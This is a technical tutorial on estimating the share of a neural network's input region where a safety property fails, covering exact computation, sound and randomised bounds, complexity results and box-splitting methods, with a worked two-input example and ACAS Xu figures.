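# Estimating how much of an input space makes a model fail: exact values, sound bounds and over-approximation

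## What is being measured, and the kinds of answer one can get

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in some region, not only on tested inputs. Programs that do this, called verifiers, normally report either that the rule holds throughout the region or that it does not, in which case they usually supply an input that breaks it. Quantitative verification starts from the second result and tries to determine how much of the region the failures take up.

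A yes/no verdict cannot distinguish a network that breaks a rule almost everywhere from one that breaks it in a tiny part of the input space, because the verifier stops once it finds one bad input. For example, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft and a standard benchmark in the field, consists of 45 small networks. One rule that researchers check, φ2, is that a network must not give its highest score to "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, report that 34 of the 45 networks break φ2. All 34 get the same verdict, so an engineer cannot use it to decide which network most needs repair.

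### Networks, properties and the failing fraction

The networks in question are mostly feedforward networks, which pass their input through a sequence of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The usual function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into flat-sided regions and the output is given by a linear formula within each region.

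A property is a required input-output rule. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write it as the implication that if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. X is the region under study, usually a box, which is one interval for each input variable. Y is the set of acceptable outputs. Many tools instead expect Y to be the set of unacceptable outputs, and Marzari and colleagues follow this convention. SAT ("satisfiable") then means that a violation exists, and UNSAT means that there is none.

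Two definitions follow directly.

failing set = all x in X for which f(x) is not in Y

failing fraction = vol(failing set) / vol(X)

Volume means length for one input, area for two, and the higher-dimensional equivalent for more. The ratio is well defined whenever X has non-zero volume and linear inequalities define Y, because networks of this kind are continuous functions, as Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) explain in a footnote to *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*. They work with the complementary share. Their "quantitative property" holds when at least a proportion p of the input region maps into the desired output set, so a failing fraction of at most 5% corresponds to p = 0.95.

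When the region has finitely many points, the failing fraction is the share of those points that fail. Marzari and colleagues define their "violation rate" this way and treat a continuous region as a very fine grid. Either definition gives every part of the region equal weight, so the result is a probability of failure only if inputs are uniformly distributed over the region, which is seldom true in practice.

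### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the network

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The property is that y must be at most 1.5 on the whole unit square.

Neither input is negative, so the first ReLU outputs x1 + x2. When x1 ≥ x2, the second ReLU outputs x1 − x2, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. When x1 < x2, it outputs zero, so y = x1 + x2. In both cases, y = x2 + min(x1, x2).

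At the corner (1, 1) the output is 2, so the property is false, and a verifier could stop there. Finding the failing fraction requires the area of the region where the output exceeds 1.5. Where x1 ≥ x2, this happens when x2 > 0.75, which gives a triangle with corners (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0.75) and (1, 1). Its two short sides are 0.25 long, so its area is 1/32. Where x1 < x2, it happens when x1 + x2 > 1.5, which gives a triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 1). Its base is 0.5 and its height is 0.25, so its area is 1/16. The two triangles share only an edge, so their combined area is 1/16 + 1/32 = 3/32. The square has area 1, so the failing fraction is exactly 3/32, or 9.375%.

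Counting gives nearly the same figure. If each input can take only the 101 values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the square becomes a grid of 10,201 points, of which 950, or 9.31%, fail. This answer is also exact, but it measures the share of grid points rather than the share of area. The difference between the two approaches zero as the grid gets finer.

### Four kinds of answer

The value 3/32 is exact, meaning that it equals the failing fraction. Computing it here involved two triangles. For networks of realistic size, exact computation is usually infeasible, so most published figures are not exact.

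A sound bound is less precise than an exact value, but it is certain to hold and can be established without knowing that value. The failing fraction cannot exceed a sound upper bound or fall below a sound lower bound. In the example, every failing point has x1 of at least 0.5 and x2 of at least 0.75, so the failing set fits inside a box of area 0.5 × 0.25, which is 12.5% of the square. This box is an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole failing set and possibly more. Every point at which both inputs exceed 0.75 is a failing point, so these points form an under-approximation, a set that lies wholly inside the failing set. They make up 6.25% of the square. The failing fraction therefore lies between 6.25% and 12.5%.

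*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) proves that its algorithm has valid lower and upper bounds at every step, so a user can stop it once the gap between them is narrow enough. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also computes a guaranteed range, in this case for the probability that the network's output is safe.

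A randomised bound looks the same as a deterministic one in a results table, but its guarantee is weaker. The algorithm makes random choices as it runs, and the resulting bound is correct with a stated probability. CountingProVe, the method of Marzari and colleagues, produces bounds of this kind. On one small network, their exact counter took 234 minutes to compute the true value, 20.78%. CountingProVe took 42 minutes to give an interval from 19.7% to 22.6%, which contains the true value, with a stated confidence of at least 99%. That confidence is the probability, over the method's random choices, that the interval is correct, not a share of inputs. Over many runs, perhaps one interval in a hundred would be wrong, and the output would not show which one.

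A plain sampled estimate is made by drawing inputs uniformly from the region, running the network on each, and reporting the share that fails. With 1,000 draws on the example network, the estimate would typically differ from the exact value of 9.375% by about 0.9 percentage points in either direction. With only 20 draws, there is about a one-in-seven chance that every input passes and the estimate is zero. A statistical calculation can turn the estimate into a randomised bound with a stated confidence level, but the percentage alone comes with no guarantee.

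Ordinary test runs are a worse guide to the failing share than a uniform sample, because they visit only the inputs that the model's own behaviour leads to. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) ran 25 trained agents across a grid with obstacles, for about 120,000 actions each, and saw no collisions. Their verification tool then reported failing shares of 0.05% to 0.09% of the input domain. When they started the agents near the inputs the tool had found, the agents collided roughly 1% to 2% of the time.

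The term "violation rate" can refer to any of the four kinds of answer. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli introduced it in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) as the percentage of the input area that causes a violation, but they estimated each range of outputs from sampled points, which can miss the extremes. Marzari and colleagues use it to mean the exact ratio. The 2024 paper by Corsi and colleagues describes the tool ProVe as over-approximating the unsafe region, which would make its violation rate an upper bound. However, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) describes ProVe as "an exact count method".

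### Sound programs and sound numbers

The word "sound" describes programs as well as numbers. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds", and complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property is violated. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is therefore sound but useless. Boetius and colleagues also call a verifier unsound if it returns a false counterexample, and they call it complete if it always reaches a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Under both definitions, a sound verifier never declares a false property proven, which is what matters most here.

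One can compute a sound upper bound on the failing share of a region by cutting the region into boxes and running a sound verifier on each. Boxes for which the verifier returns "holds" contain no failing input, so the remaining boxes contain the entire failing set, and their share of the region's volume is the bound. The verifier need not be complete, because an "unknown" box stays in the remainder, where it can loosen the bound but not make it wrong. Marzari and colleagues mention the same effect for their exact counter, which needs a verifier that is both sound and complete. With an incomplete verifier, the count may become an over-approximation.

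A lower bound needs more evidence. A box can count towards it only once the verifier has proved that every input in the box fails, because one failing input proves nothing about the rest.

Some authors use "sound" more loosely. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, Meel and colleagues (2019) offer "PAC-style soundness", where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and the estimates fall within a controllable error of the true count. Boetius and colleagues call an algorithm "probably sound" if its proofs are valid only with a preset probability. Both guarantees may be useful, but neither is a sound bound in the strict sense.

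Even in the strict sense, soundness is a property of an algorithm on paper, and the code that implements it can be unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes SoundnessBench, a set of test cases built to expose this. Every property in it is false, and in some cases the failing inputs are hard for standard search methods to find, so a verifier that returns a proof on any of them most likely has a bug. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) mentions that solvers' internal heuristics can also break soundness. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that they do not account for floating-point error in their probability calculations.

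### Uses of the number

Marzari and colleagues list choosing between models as the first use for these estimates. They publish confidence intervals for five of the ACAS Xu networks on φ2. One runs from 0.45% to 5.01%, another from 2.35% to 5.22%, and all five include the range from 2.35% to 3.43%. At the stated confidence, each network fails on a nonzero share of the region, but the overlap means that the intervals can't be used to rank any two of them. That would require one network's upper bound to be below the other's lower bound.

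Training aims to reduce the failing fraction and can use the failing set as a source of examples. Rougher answers are good enough for this purpose. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses approximate enumeration of unsafe regions to guide the training of safety certificates, which are networks whose outputs serve as evidence that a controlled system stays safe. The enumeration has only a probabilistic guarantee, and a formal verifier does the final certification. Enumeration errors can therefore waste some training effort, but they don't weaken the final proof.

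A shield guards a deployed model by blocking or replacing its action when the input falls in a region where the model is known to fail, so it needs the failing set itself as well as its size. If the shield relies on an under-approximation of that set, it misses the failing inputs outside the approximation. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists shielding among the uses of such regions, along with judging how severe the remaining risk is from their size or from the probability that inputs fall inside them.

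## When the exact fraction can be computed, and why it usually cannot

The small example has an exact answer because its network uses a different linear formula on each half of the square, so the failing set is two triangles. The same calculation works for any ReLU network if someone can list all its linear pieces. A second method, which doesn't need the list, keeps cutting the region in half until a verifier can show that each part is wholly safe or wholly failing. Both methods give exact answers on small enough problems, but the computation they need can grow very rapidly with the number of inputs and neurons.

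### Adding up the linear pieces

At any input, each ReLU in a network is either on (passing its input through) or off (outputting zero). The activation pattern lists which ReLUs are on and which are off. The network applies the same linear formula to all inputs with the same pattern. These inputs also satisfy the same linear inequalities, one for each ReLU, so within a box they form a polytope, a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities.

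Each pattern that occurs in the region has its own inequalities and its own formula for the output. Together with the inequality that makes the output unacceptable, these define a polytope of failing inputs. The failing fraction is the total volume of these polytopes divided by the volume of the region. If an acceptable output has to satisfy several inequalities at once, it is simpler to add up the safe volume and subtract it from the volume of the region. Computers store weights as fractions, so software that works with fractions throughout can do all of this without rounding error.

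The example network has two ReLUs and therefore at most four activation patterns. ReLU(x1 + x2) is off only at the corner (0, 0), which has no area, so only the two patterns where it is on affect the fraction. These are the two cases worked through earlier, and the areas of their triangles add up to 3/32.

The difficulty is the number of pieces. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line. Suppose we draw these lines one at a time. The tenth line crosses at most nine earlier lines, which divide it into at most ten segments, and each segment cuts one existing region in two. The tenth line therefore adds at most ten regions, the eleventh at most eleven, and so on. With 64 neurons the maximum is 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 64) = 2,081 pieces. For n neurons and d inputs, the general formula is

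maximum number of pieces = C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. With 64 neurons and five inputs the maximum is 8,303,633, and with ten inputs it is about 184 billion.

Further layers can divide these pieces again. Within each piece made by the first layer, the second layer's inputs are linear functions of the original inputs, so its neurons can divide that piece just as the first layer divided the whole region. Two layers of 32 neurons therefore produce at most 529 × 529 = 279,841 pieces with two inputs, and at most about 59 billion with five. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 1.8 × 10^38 for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons.

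Depth can produce many pieces even when a network has only one input. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and each further application doubles the number of pieces. A network that applies it 30 times has only 60 neurons but more than a billion pieces.

These formulas give the maximum number of pieces, and the true number may be much lower. For two neurons and two inputs the maximum is four, but the example network has only two pieces inside the square. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting the pieces is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the count is hard.

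### Cutting the region until no box is mixed

The exact counter of Marzari and colleagues uses a sound and complete verifier instead of listing pieces. It runs the verifier twice on each box, first to look for a failing input and then for a safe one. A box with no failing input adds nothing to the count, and a box with no safe input counts entirely as failing. If the verifier finds both, the counter cuts the box in half and repeats the procedure on each half. Any sound and complete verifier will work, so the counter benefits from improvements in verifiers.

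On a continuous region, this procedure ends only if the edges of the failing set line up with the cuts. In the example, part of the edge lies along x2 = 0.75, and two rounds of halving reach that line exactly (points on the line have no area, so they can be ignored). The other part runs diagonally from (0.5, 1) to (0.75, 0.75). Any box that the diagonal passes through contains both failing and safe inputs, so the counter must cut it, and the diagonal then passes through at least one of the halves. There is one mixed box at side 1/4, two at side 1/8, four at side 1/16, and 256 at side 1/1024. Their total area approaches zero but never reaches it. Slanted edges are the normal case, because a network's output usually depends on weighted sums of several inputs.

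Marzari and colleagues assume that the region contains finitely many inputs, so their algorithm terminates. The boxes eventually shrink to single points, each of which is either safe or failing. They illustrate this with a different two-input network on a grid of 10,201 points, of which 8,951 fail, for a violation rate of 87.7%.

That illustration seems to be schematic. The 1,250 safe points would exactly fill a block of 25 by 50 grid points, a convenient shape for a method that cuts along the axes. But the weights printed in Marzari and colleagues' diagram appear to describe a network that fails wherever the second input is less than 0.8 times the first. That failure region is a triangle covering 40% of the square, and its slanted edge would require many more cuts.

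Marzari and colleagues argue that a grid is no practical limitation because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. A grid at machine precision would be harmless, but their main experiments use a coarser step of 0.001. They also say their method would not need a grid if the verifier handled continuous inputs. However, even a perfect continuous verifier would find both safe and failing inputs in every box along the diagonal edge.

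A grid count can lie on either side of the continuous value, as the example network shows:

| Grid step | Grid points | Failing points | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 12 | 9.92% |
| 0.01 | 10,201 | 950 | 9.31% |
| 0.001 | 1,002,001 | 93,875 | 9.37% |
| Continuous square | – | – | 9.375% |

The coarsest grid overstates the failing fraction and the other two understate it, so a grid count is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the failing share of the volume. A failing strip narrower than the grid step could fall between the points and give a count of zero. If the actual inputs are discrete, as with a sensor that reports whole numbers, a grid that matches the values the sensor can produce avoids this problem.

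### Why no exact method is fast on every network

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that cleverer programming will not make the exact computation fast. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has even one failing input is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for all of them, and nobody has found one.

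A proposed failing input is easy to check by running the network on it. To show that finding one is hard, Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables. Each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "x1 is true" or "x4 is false". The task is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables satisfies every clause.

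The corresponding network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "x4 is false" becomes 1 − x4. If q1, q2 and q3 are the values of the three conditions in a clause, the network computes

clause value = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

which is 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 if none does. The network then adds up the clause values. With n clauses, the output reaches n exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. Now take the property that the output must stay below n. A failing input is a satisfying assignment, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

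The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions when a computer can check each solution quickly. A #P-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting failing inputs is #P-complete, which they point out does not follow automatically from NP-completeness. Their proof works because the translation from 3-SAT preserves the number of solutions, with each satisfying assignment corresponding to exactly one failing input. Anyone who could count failing inputs quickly could therefore quickly count the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula, which is known to be a #P-complete problem.

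The one-to-one match depends on restricting each input to 0 or 1, which Marzari and colleagues do for simplicity. Without the restriction, it breaks down for the formula with three variables and all eight clauses that can be formed with one condition on each variable, either that it is true or that it is false. Every assignment violates one of these clauses, so the formula has no solutions and none of the eight 0/1 inputs fails. But at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), each condition has the value 0.5, the conditions in each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause value is 1. The output is therefore 8, which breaks the property. The network fails wherever the distances of the three inputs from their nearest whole numbers add up to at least 1, which is exactly one sixth (about 16.7%) of the cube.

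A volume is also not a count of solutions, so the continuous problem does not fit the definition of #P. Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, states the theorem in a weaker form, that the counting problem is #P-hard. This means that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P, but not that it belongs to #P.

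The continuous problem is still hard, for a different reason. Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard when the number of dimensions can grow, even if the polytope is a cube cut by one flat plane. This corresponds to a network with no ReLUs whose output is a single weighted sum of the inputs. We can easily check whether the output can exceed a limit by setting each input to whichever end of its interval makes the output larger, but finding the exact share of inputs for which it does is #P-hard. The standard formula for this volume has one term for each corner of the cube, so it has 32 terms with five inputs and about 10^30 with 100.

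Approximating a volume is much easier than calculating it exactly. In 1991 Dyer, Frieze and Ravi Kannan published a randomised algorithm that estimates the volume of a convex body, such as a polytope, to within any chosen percentage error, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. The estimate is not a sound bound, and the algorithm handles one convex body at a time, so it does not help much if the failing set consists of billions of polytopes.

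For networks with few inputs, computing volumes is not the bottleneck. If the number of layers is also fixed, the maximum number of pieces grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. For example, with two inputs and one hidden layer, it grows with the square of the layer's size. But even with few inputs, verification can be hard if the network has many layers. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and any number of layers. Verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer and is NP-complete with four. The cases of two and three neurons per layer are open.

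The proof by Bournez and colleagues encodes a true/false assignment in the digits of one number. In base 4, a digit 1 stands for true and a digit 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The network processes the digits one by one and uses a second number to track unsatisfied clauses. Suppose the formula has two clauses, "x1 is true or x2 is false" and "x1 is false or x2 is true". The input 7/16 violates the second clause, and the network outputs 3/4. The input 5/16, which stands for "true, true", satisfies both, and the network outputs 0. Bournez and colleagues show that counting the zeros on the finite set of numbers that encode assignments is #P-complete with three neurons per layer. Even deciding whether more than half of these numbers give zero is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Whether the counting result extends to all numbers between 0 and 1 is still open.

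### What sizes are feasible

In the 2023 experiments of Marzari and colleagues, the exact counter took between 196 and 234 minutes on three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With hidden layers of the same size but more inputs, it gave no answer within 24 hours on three networks with five inputs and one with ten. It also gave no answer within 24 hours on any of the 34 ACAS Xu networks they tested. Their randomised counter returned intervals on all of these networks.

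Finding a single violation was far quicker. With α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, Marzari and colleagues took about eight seconds to find a failing input on each of three ACAS Xu networks. On two others, the verifier proved property φ2 in 74 and 85 seconds, which shows that their failing fraction is exactly zero.

The counter's time of more than three hours is long for networks with two inputs. At a grid step of 0.001, the square has about a million points, and each run of such a network takes roughly 1,100 multiplications, so an ordinary computer could test every point in seconds. Adding up the failing area in each linear piece would also be practical, because there are at most 279,841 polygons, and it would give the true area instead of a grid count. Most of the counter's time must therefore come from running a general-purpose verifier repeatedly, not from the difficulty of these problems.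 With five inputs, both shortcuts become unattractive, because the same grid has about 10^15 points and the maximum number of pieces is 59 billion.

The thesis by Marzari reports much faster runs with a program called ProVe_SLR. It keeps the limits on each neuron's value as linear formulas in the inputs for as long as possible, which gives tighter output ranges and so requires fewer cuts. It also checks many boxes at the same time on a graphics processor. On a desktop computer, it returned the following values for networks on which the older type of counter had given no answer in 24 hours:

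| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Violation rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 4.3 | 5 | 6 × 50 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| ACAS Xu 4.9 | 5 | 6 × 50 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| ACAS Xu 5.8 | 5 | 6 × 50 | 2.2% | 4 h 35 min |
| Robot navigation, three networks | 9 | 2 × 16 | 20.88% to 27.98% | 3 h 12 min to 4 h 20 min |
| Robot navigation | 13 | 2 × 64 | 22.13% | 5 h 41 min |

The nine-input networks took less time than the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs but almost ten times as many neurons. The number of inputs alone therefore doesn't predict running time well.

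Marzari describes these values as exact, but the printed algorithm would never finish on a failure region with a slanted edge, because it continues until no mixed box is left and the thesis treats the inputs as continuous. A real run has to stop at some smallest box size or at the limits of computer arithmetic, and the result then depends on how the program counts the boxes that are still mixed. The printed algorithm specifies neither a smallest box size nor how to count those boxes. The ACAS Xu values agree with the earlier randomised intervals for the same networks (1.3% to 3.61%, 0.10% to 2.61% and 1.96% to 4.65%), but these intervals are too wide to confirm the second decimal place.

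### When to try the exact route

NP-completeness and #P-hardness describe the worst cases, and a particular network may be much easier to analyze. The 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network allow 2^300 on/off combinations, about 2 × 10^90, yet verifiers have been answering questions about these networks since 2017. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by the group that built the Reluplex verifier, explains how Reluplex avoids checking every combination. It first sets the ReLU constraints aside and solves the linear part of the problem. The bounds it derives along the way often show that a ReLU is always on or always off in the region under study, so it can skip the other case. This also helps with computing exact volumes, because few neurons may switch within a small region, and the number of pieces can then be tiny even if the network is large.

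The first step is to run an ordinary verifier, because if it proves that the property holds, the failing fraction is exactly zero. If the property is false, the next step is to calculate the maximum number of pieces from the formula, counting only the inputs that vary within the region, since a fixed input adds no dimension. If the maximum is below roughly ten million and only a few inputs vary, adding up the pieces is reasonable. If it is higher, the actual number may still be manageable, and a trial run with a time limit takes little effort. For genuinely discrete inputs, testing every point is the simplest exact method as long as there are no more than about a billion points.

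With roughly five to thirteen varying inputs, recursive cutting may finish in hours on a small network, but the time is hard to predict. It is best to use a program that records the total volume of the boxes it has not settled, because even an unfinished run then gives sound lower and upper bounds. A counter that reports only a final total gives no result if it has not finished after 24 hours.

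## Computing upper and lower bounds by splitting the input space into boxes

Recursively splitting the input space into boxes gives sound lower and upper bounds on the failing fraction, even if the process never finishes. It only requires a way to compute, for each box, a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce there, so a complete verifier isn't necessary.

### From one box to two bounds

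Interval propagation is the way to get such a range with the least computation. It takes a box through the network one layer at a time, computing a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. For the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight, and for the lower bound it does the opposite. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so the method applies it to both bounds. The whole computation takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network on a single input.

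On the whole unit square, the example network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) has x1 + x2 between 0 and 2 and x1 − x2 between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, the ranges are 0 to 2 and 0 to 1, so interval propagation computes an output range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 2 − 0 = 2. The true range is 0 to 2. An output of −1 would need x1 + x2 to be 0, which happens only at (0, 0), and x1 − x2 to be 1, which happens only at (1, 0). Interval propagation ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same inputs, so its ranges always contain the true range but are often too wide.

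The full procedure is as follows.

1. Propagate the box to get an output range.
2. If every value in the range is acceptable, label the box safe. If every value is unacceptable, label it failing. Otherwise label it undecided.
3. Cut each undecided box in half across one input, and return to step 1 with the halves.
4. Stop cutting a box once it is narrower than a set precision, or stop the whole run when time is up. Boxes that are still waiting count as undecided.
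5. Add up the volumes:

lower bound = failing volume / volume of the region

upper bound = (failing volume + undecided volume) / volume of the region

Both bounds hold however wide the ranges are. The true outputs for a box always lie inside its computed range, so a box labelled safe contains no failing input and a box labelled failing contains nothing else. Hence

failing volume ≤ volume of the failing set ≤ failing volume + undecided volume.

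Ranges that are too wide only leave more boxes undecided, just as a verifier's "unknown" answers do.

The method is older than neural network verification. In *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*, Jaulin and Walter (1993) wanted to fit models to measurements with known maximum errors. They looked for all the parameter values that keep the model's predictions within those errors, rather than a single best fit. They called this set inversion, which means finding all the inputs that a function f sends into a given set Y of outputs. If f is a neural network and Y is the set of unacceptable outputs, those inputs are the failing set.

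Jaulin and Walter's algorithm, SIVIA (set inversion via interval analysis), sorts boxes into "feasible", "unfeasible" and "indeterminate", and bisects the indeterminate ones down to a chosen width. It works for any function for which one can compute a box that encloses the outputs and shrinks to a point as the input box does. The shrinking is needed only for convergence, which they prove in *Set Inversion via Interval-Analysis for Nonlinear Bounded-Error Estimation* (1993). *Guaranteed nonlinear parameter estimation from bounded-error data via interval analysis* (1993) already gives guaranteed estimates of the set's volume. The main weakness, which Jaulin and Walter also noted, is that computing time grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They considered problems with fewer than about ten parameters to be realistic.

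### Two sources of looseness

Suppose we cut the unit square into an n-by-n grid of equal boxes and label each box, counting any output above 1.5 as a failure. The table gives the resulting bounds on the failing fraction, whose true value is 0.09375. The last column uses a complete verifier, which labels every box correctly.

| n | Boxes | Bounds from interval propagation | Bounds from a complete verifier |
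|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 to 0.1875 | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.0469 to 0.1406 | 0.0781 to 0.1094 |
| 16 | 256 | 0.0703 to 0.1172 | 0.0859 to 0.1016 |

(A box whose range starts at exactly 1.5 counts as failing here, because this network's output equals 1.5 only along lines, which have no area.)

Even the complete verifier leaves a gap from the mixed boxes along the edge of the failing set, and only smaller boxes can reduce it. Interval propagation adds a second error because its output ranges are too wide. At n = 4, the box with x1 from 0.75 to 1 and x2 from 0.5 to 0.75 is safe, since the output there is 2·x2 and never exceeds 1.5. But interval propagation gives an output range of 0.75 to 1.75, so the box stays undecided.

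The cause is again the shared input. In this part of the square the output doesn't depend on x1, but x1 appears in both neurons, so interval propagation extends the output range at both ends by the box's width in x1. It therefore can't classify the row of boxes just below the line x2 = 0.75, which are safe, or the row just above it, which fail. At n = 8 it leaves six boxes undecided, of which two straddle the edge, two are safe and two fail.

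As n doubles from 4 onwards, the gap is 1/(4n) with the complete verifier and 3/(4n) with interval propagation, so two-thirds of the interval propagation gap comes from wide ranges. Getting the gap below one percentage point takes n = 32 with the verifier and n = 128 with interval propagation. Whether the verifier is worth using depends on how much longer it takes per box.

A decided box needs no further cuts, so the program doesn't have to propagate every box of a fine grid. If it starts from the whole square and quarters only the undecided boxes, it gets the interval bounds for n = 16 after 45 propagations instead of 256. For n = 1,024, it needs 3,069 propagations instead of more than a million, and the gap between the bounds is 0.07 percentage points.

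This saving shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The edge of the failing set is a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, so halving the width of the boxes along all d inputs multiplies the number of boxes along the edge by about 2^(d−1), while the gap only halves. Making the gap ten times smaller takes about ten times as many boxes with two inputs, 10,000 times as many with five, and a billion times as many with ten.

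### ProVe

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the procedure to networks that choose actions. Such a network has one output for each action and takes the action with the highest output. A typical property is that a robot with an obstacle close on its right never turns right. Their program, ProVe, stores all its boxes in one matrix, with a row for each box and two columns for each input, which hold the ends of the interval. It then works in rounds:

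1. It cuts every box in half across one input. A single matrix multiplication does this for all boxes at once.
2. It propagates the boxes in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU), which is possible because no box depends on any other.
3. It compares the output ranges. If the range for "turn right" lies wholly below the range for another action, the network never turns right in that box, and the property holds there. If it lies wholly above all the others, every input in the box violates the property. If the ranges overlap, the box stays undecided.
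4. It removes the settled boxes, updates the violation rate and starts again with the rest.

Corsi and colleagues show the effect of one cut on a small network whose inputs run from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 5. Interval propagation gives an output range of 6 to 56. After one cut across the first input, the ranges of the two halves together cover 8 to 54. The cut narrows the range by 8% but doubles the work, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the depth of splitting. Thirty rounds of cutting every box produce about a billion boxes if the program settles none on the way.

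A precision parameter, ε, ensures that ProVe eventually stops. For a navigating robot, Corsi and colleagues set it to the precision of the robot's laser sensor. In their published matrices, ε also leaves a thin gap between the two halves of every cut interval. With ε = 0.01, the interval from 0 to 1 becomes 0 to 0.49 and 0.51 to 1. This is harmless if no sensor reading can fall in the gap, but in a continuous region the gap contains unchecked inputs, so a sound upper bound has to include the volume of the gaps.

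Comparing separate ranges also loses information. If two outputs each vary a lot over a box, their ranges can overlap even when one output is always above the other. One remedy is to add a final layer that subtracts one output from the other, and to check the sign of the result. Corsi and colleagues avoided this because it means modifying the network by hand and adds some overhead. The extra layer also helps little with plain interval propagation, which does not track how the two outputs rise and fall together, unless the program merges the subtraction into the last layer's weights.

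On 15 standard properties of the ACAS Xu networks, ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total, while Neurify, a verifier whose bound propagation is tighter but less parallel, took 25,527. ProVe was about 22 times as fast overall, but only about 7.5 times as fast when one property, which took Neurify 19,352 seconds and ProVe 340, is excluded. ProVe was slower on four of the 15 properties because loading data onto the GPU took more time than verifying there saved. These timings are from 2021 and are now only of historical interest.

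### Tighter ranges and better cuts

Corsi and colleagues chose plain interval propagation partly because the tighter methods of the time were hard to run in parallel. Tighter methods no longer have this limitation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools now combine splitting with linear bound propagation on GPUs.

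For each neuron, linear bound propagation keeps two linear functions of the inputs, a lower bound and an upper bound on the neuron's value. Because both are written in terms of the inputs, shared terms can cancel. On any box where x1 − x2 is never negative, the example's output becomes (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is exact. Some looseness remains only on boxes where x1 − x2 changes sign, because the program must then enclose the bent ReLU between straight lines. On the table's grids with n ≥ 4, this looseness affects the final bounds through only one box, whose lower left corner is at (0.75, 0.75). At n = 16, linear bounds give 0.0820 to 0.1016, almost as tight as the complete verifier's bounds.

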